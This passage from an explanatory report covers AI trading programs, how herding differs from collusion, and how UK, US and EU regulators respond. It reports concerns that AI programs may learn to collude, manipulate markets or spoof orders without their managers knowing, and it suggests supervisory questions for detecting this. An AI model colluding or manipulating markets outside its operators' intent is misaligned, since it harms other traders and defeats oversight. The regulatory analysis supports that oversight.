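Financial authorities worry more about herding, in which many programs trade in the same direction at once, than about collusion. Herding usually happens because the programs share data, models or mistakes. Suppose ten programs each misjudge a stock on one day in ten. If their mistakes are independent, six or more of them are wrong on the same day about once in 6,800 days. If all ten run the same model, they are all wrong together on one day in ten. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) warns that a market that copes well with random errors may not cope with shared ones.

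Colluding traders restrain their trading to earn more, whereas traders who herd can all lose money. Collusion and herding overlap when firms' programs share a bias towards small orders, as in over-pruning. Dou's bubble-building programs could also look like a herd, although they profited from buying together.

The Bank of England has discussed both problems. Jonathan Hall's 2024 speech was mainly about programs that make markets brittle and highly correlated or learn to amplify shocks. Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, has raised similar concerns about firms that rely on the same models and data. In April 2025, the Bank's Financial Policy Committee went further and warned that AI programs might collude or manipulate markets without their managers intending it or knowing about it.

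The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (November 2026) says recent incidents show how hard it is to control individual AI agents and the interactions between them. Its summary links this difficulty to cyberattacks, operational failures and firms' dependence on the same technology.

The other authorities have mostly applied their existing rules to AI. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) said in 2025 that it did not plan special rules for AI, and that year it reviewed how trading firms test and monitor their algorithms. CFTC staff reminded firms in December 2024 that using AI does not change their legal duties. In August 2025 the CFTC announced that it would replace a surveillance system from the 1990s with Nasdaq software, which should help detect spoofing more than collusion. ESMA covered AI in its 2026 guidance to national supervisors on algorithmic trading. None of these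 authorities has published a test for learned collusion between traders.

European supervisors could start by questioning firms, because EU law already lets them ask for descriptions of trading algorithms, limits and tests. They could ask whether a program was trained against copies of itself, whether it uses rivals' past behaviour, and how far ahead it counts its profits. For spoofing, they could ask whether the training simulator reacts to orders that the program later cancels. The answers would show which programs could have learned something harmful, though not whether they had, and an expensive audit could begin with those programs.
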